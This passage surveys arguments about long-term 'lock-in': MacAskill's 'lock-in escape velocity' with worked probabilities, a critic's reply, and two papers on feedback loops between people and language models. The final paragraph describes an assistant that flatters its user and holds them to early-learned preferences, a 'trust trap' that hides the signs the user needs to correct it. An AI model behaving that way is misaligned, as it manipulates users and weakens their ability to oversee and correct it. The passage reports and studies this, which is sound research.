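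He answers the objection that civilisation has always been in flux by comparing it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles. Finnveden and colleagues argue similarly that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it won't leave, it will almost certainly do so eventually. If that chance is one in a thousand, it is more likely than not to have happened after about 700 years. But the argument assumes that such states exist, and evidence from past societies can't establish that, because none was ever that stable.

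MacAskill also thinks lock-in could begin before anyone knows how to make it permanent. A government that is very likely to hold power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this reaching *lock-in escape velocity*.

The outcome depends on whether the risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first stage, and that chance halves at every later stage, it has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10 per cent while the stages keep doubling in length, the government will almost certainly lose power eventually. It would still have a 17 per cent chance of lasting through 17 stages, or about 1.3 million years, which is far longer than any government has lasted.

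MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have achieved something like lock-in. Their liberal values have lasted about 250 years in a recognisable form, and could last much longer if the country leads in AI and builds those values into AI-run institutions. The example works only if the values are described broadly, since the constitution at first protected slavery.

One critic, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, finds the arguments for path-dependence and persistence surprisingly strong, but sees no evidence that the effects on the value of the future are predictable. Immortal rulers, for example, might learn from their mistakes and become wiser than mortal ones. MacAskill expects some outcomes to be bad because, he argues, people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be cruel, and a dictator never has to answer opposing views. These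 reasons are plausible but untested for rulers who live for centuries. The criticism is about whether people can usefully influence lock-in now, not whether lock-in could happen.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a milder kind of lock-in that doesn't depend on exact copying. It simulates people who learn from a language model while the model learns from them. In one simulation, agents started undecided about whether Barack Obama was a good president and ended up, on average, 89 per cent confident that he was. In another, they became overconfident in a false belief. Each agent treated the model's answers as evidence from everyone else, although the answers partly repeated what the agent had already told it. This resembles following the majority, except that people lose track of how many independent opinions they are hearing. The simulations are much simpler than real use, as the paper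 acknowledges.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a similar loop between one person and an assistant. The assistant learns the person's preferences and serves them well, so the person trusts it, uses it more and becomes more open to its influence. That influence then holds the person to the preferences the assistant learned at the start. The paper calls this a "trust trap", and adds that an assistant that flatters its user may hide the signs that the user needs to correct it. The assistant doesn't have to outlast or overpower anyone for this to happen, but the loop is easier to escape than the lock-in MacAskill describes, because the user can still switch to another assistant or listen to a friend who disagrees.
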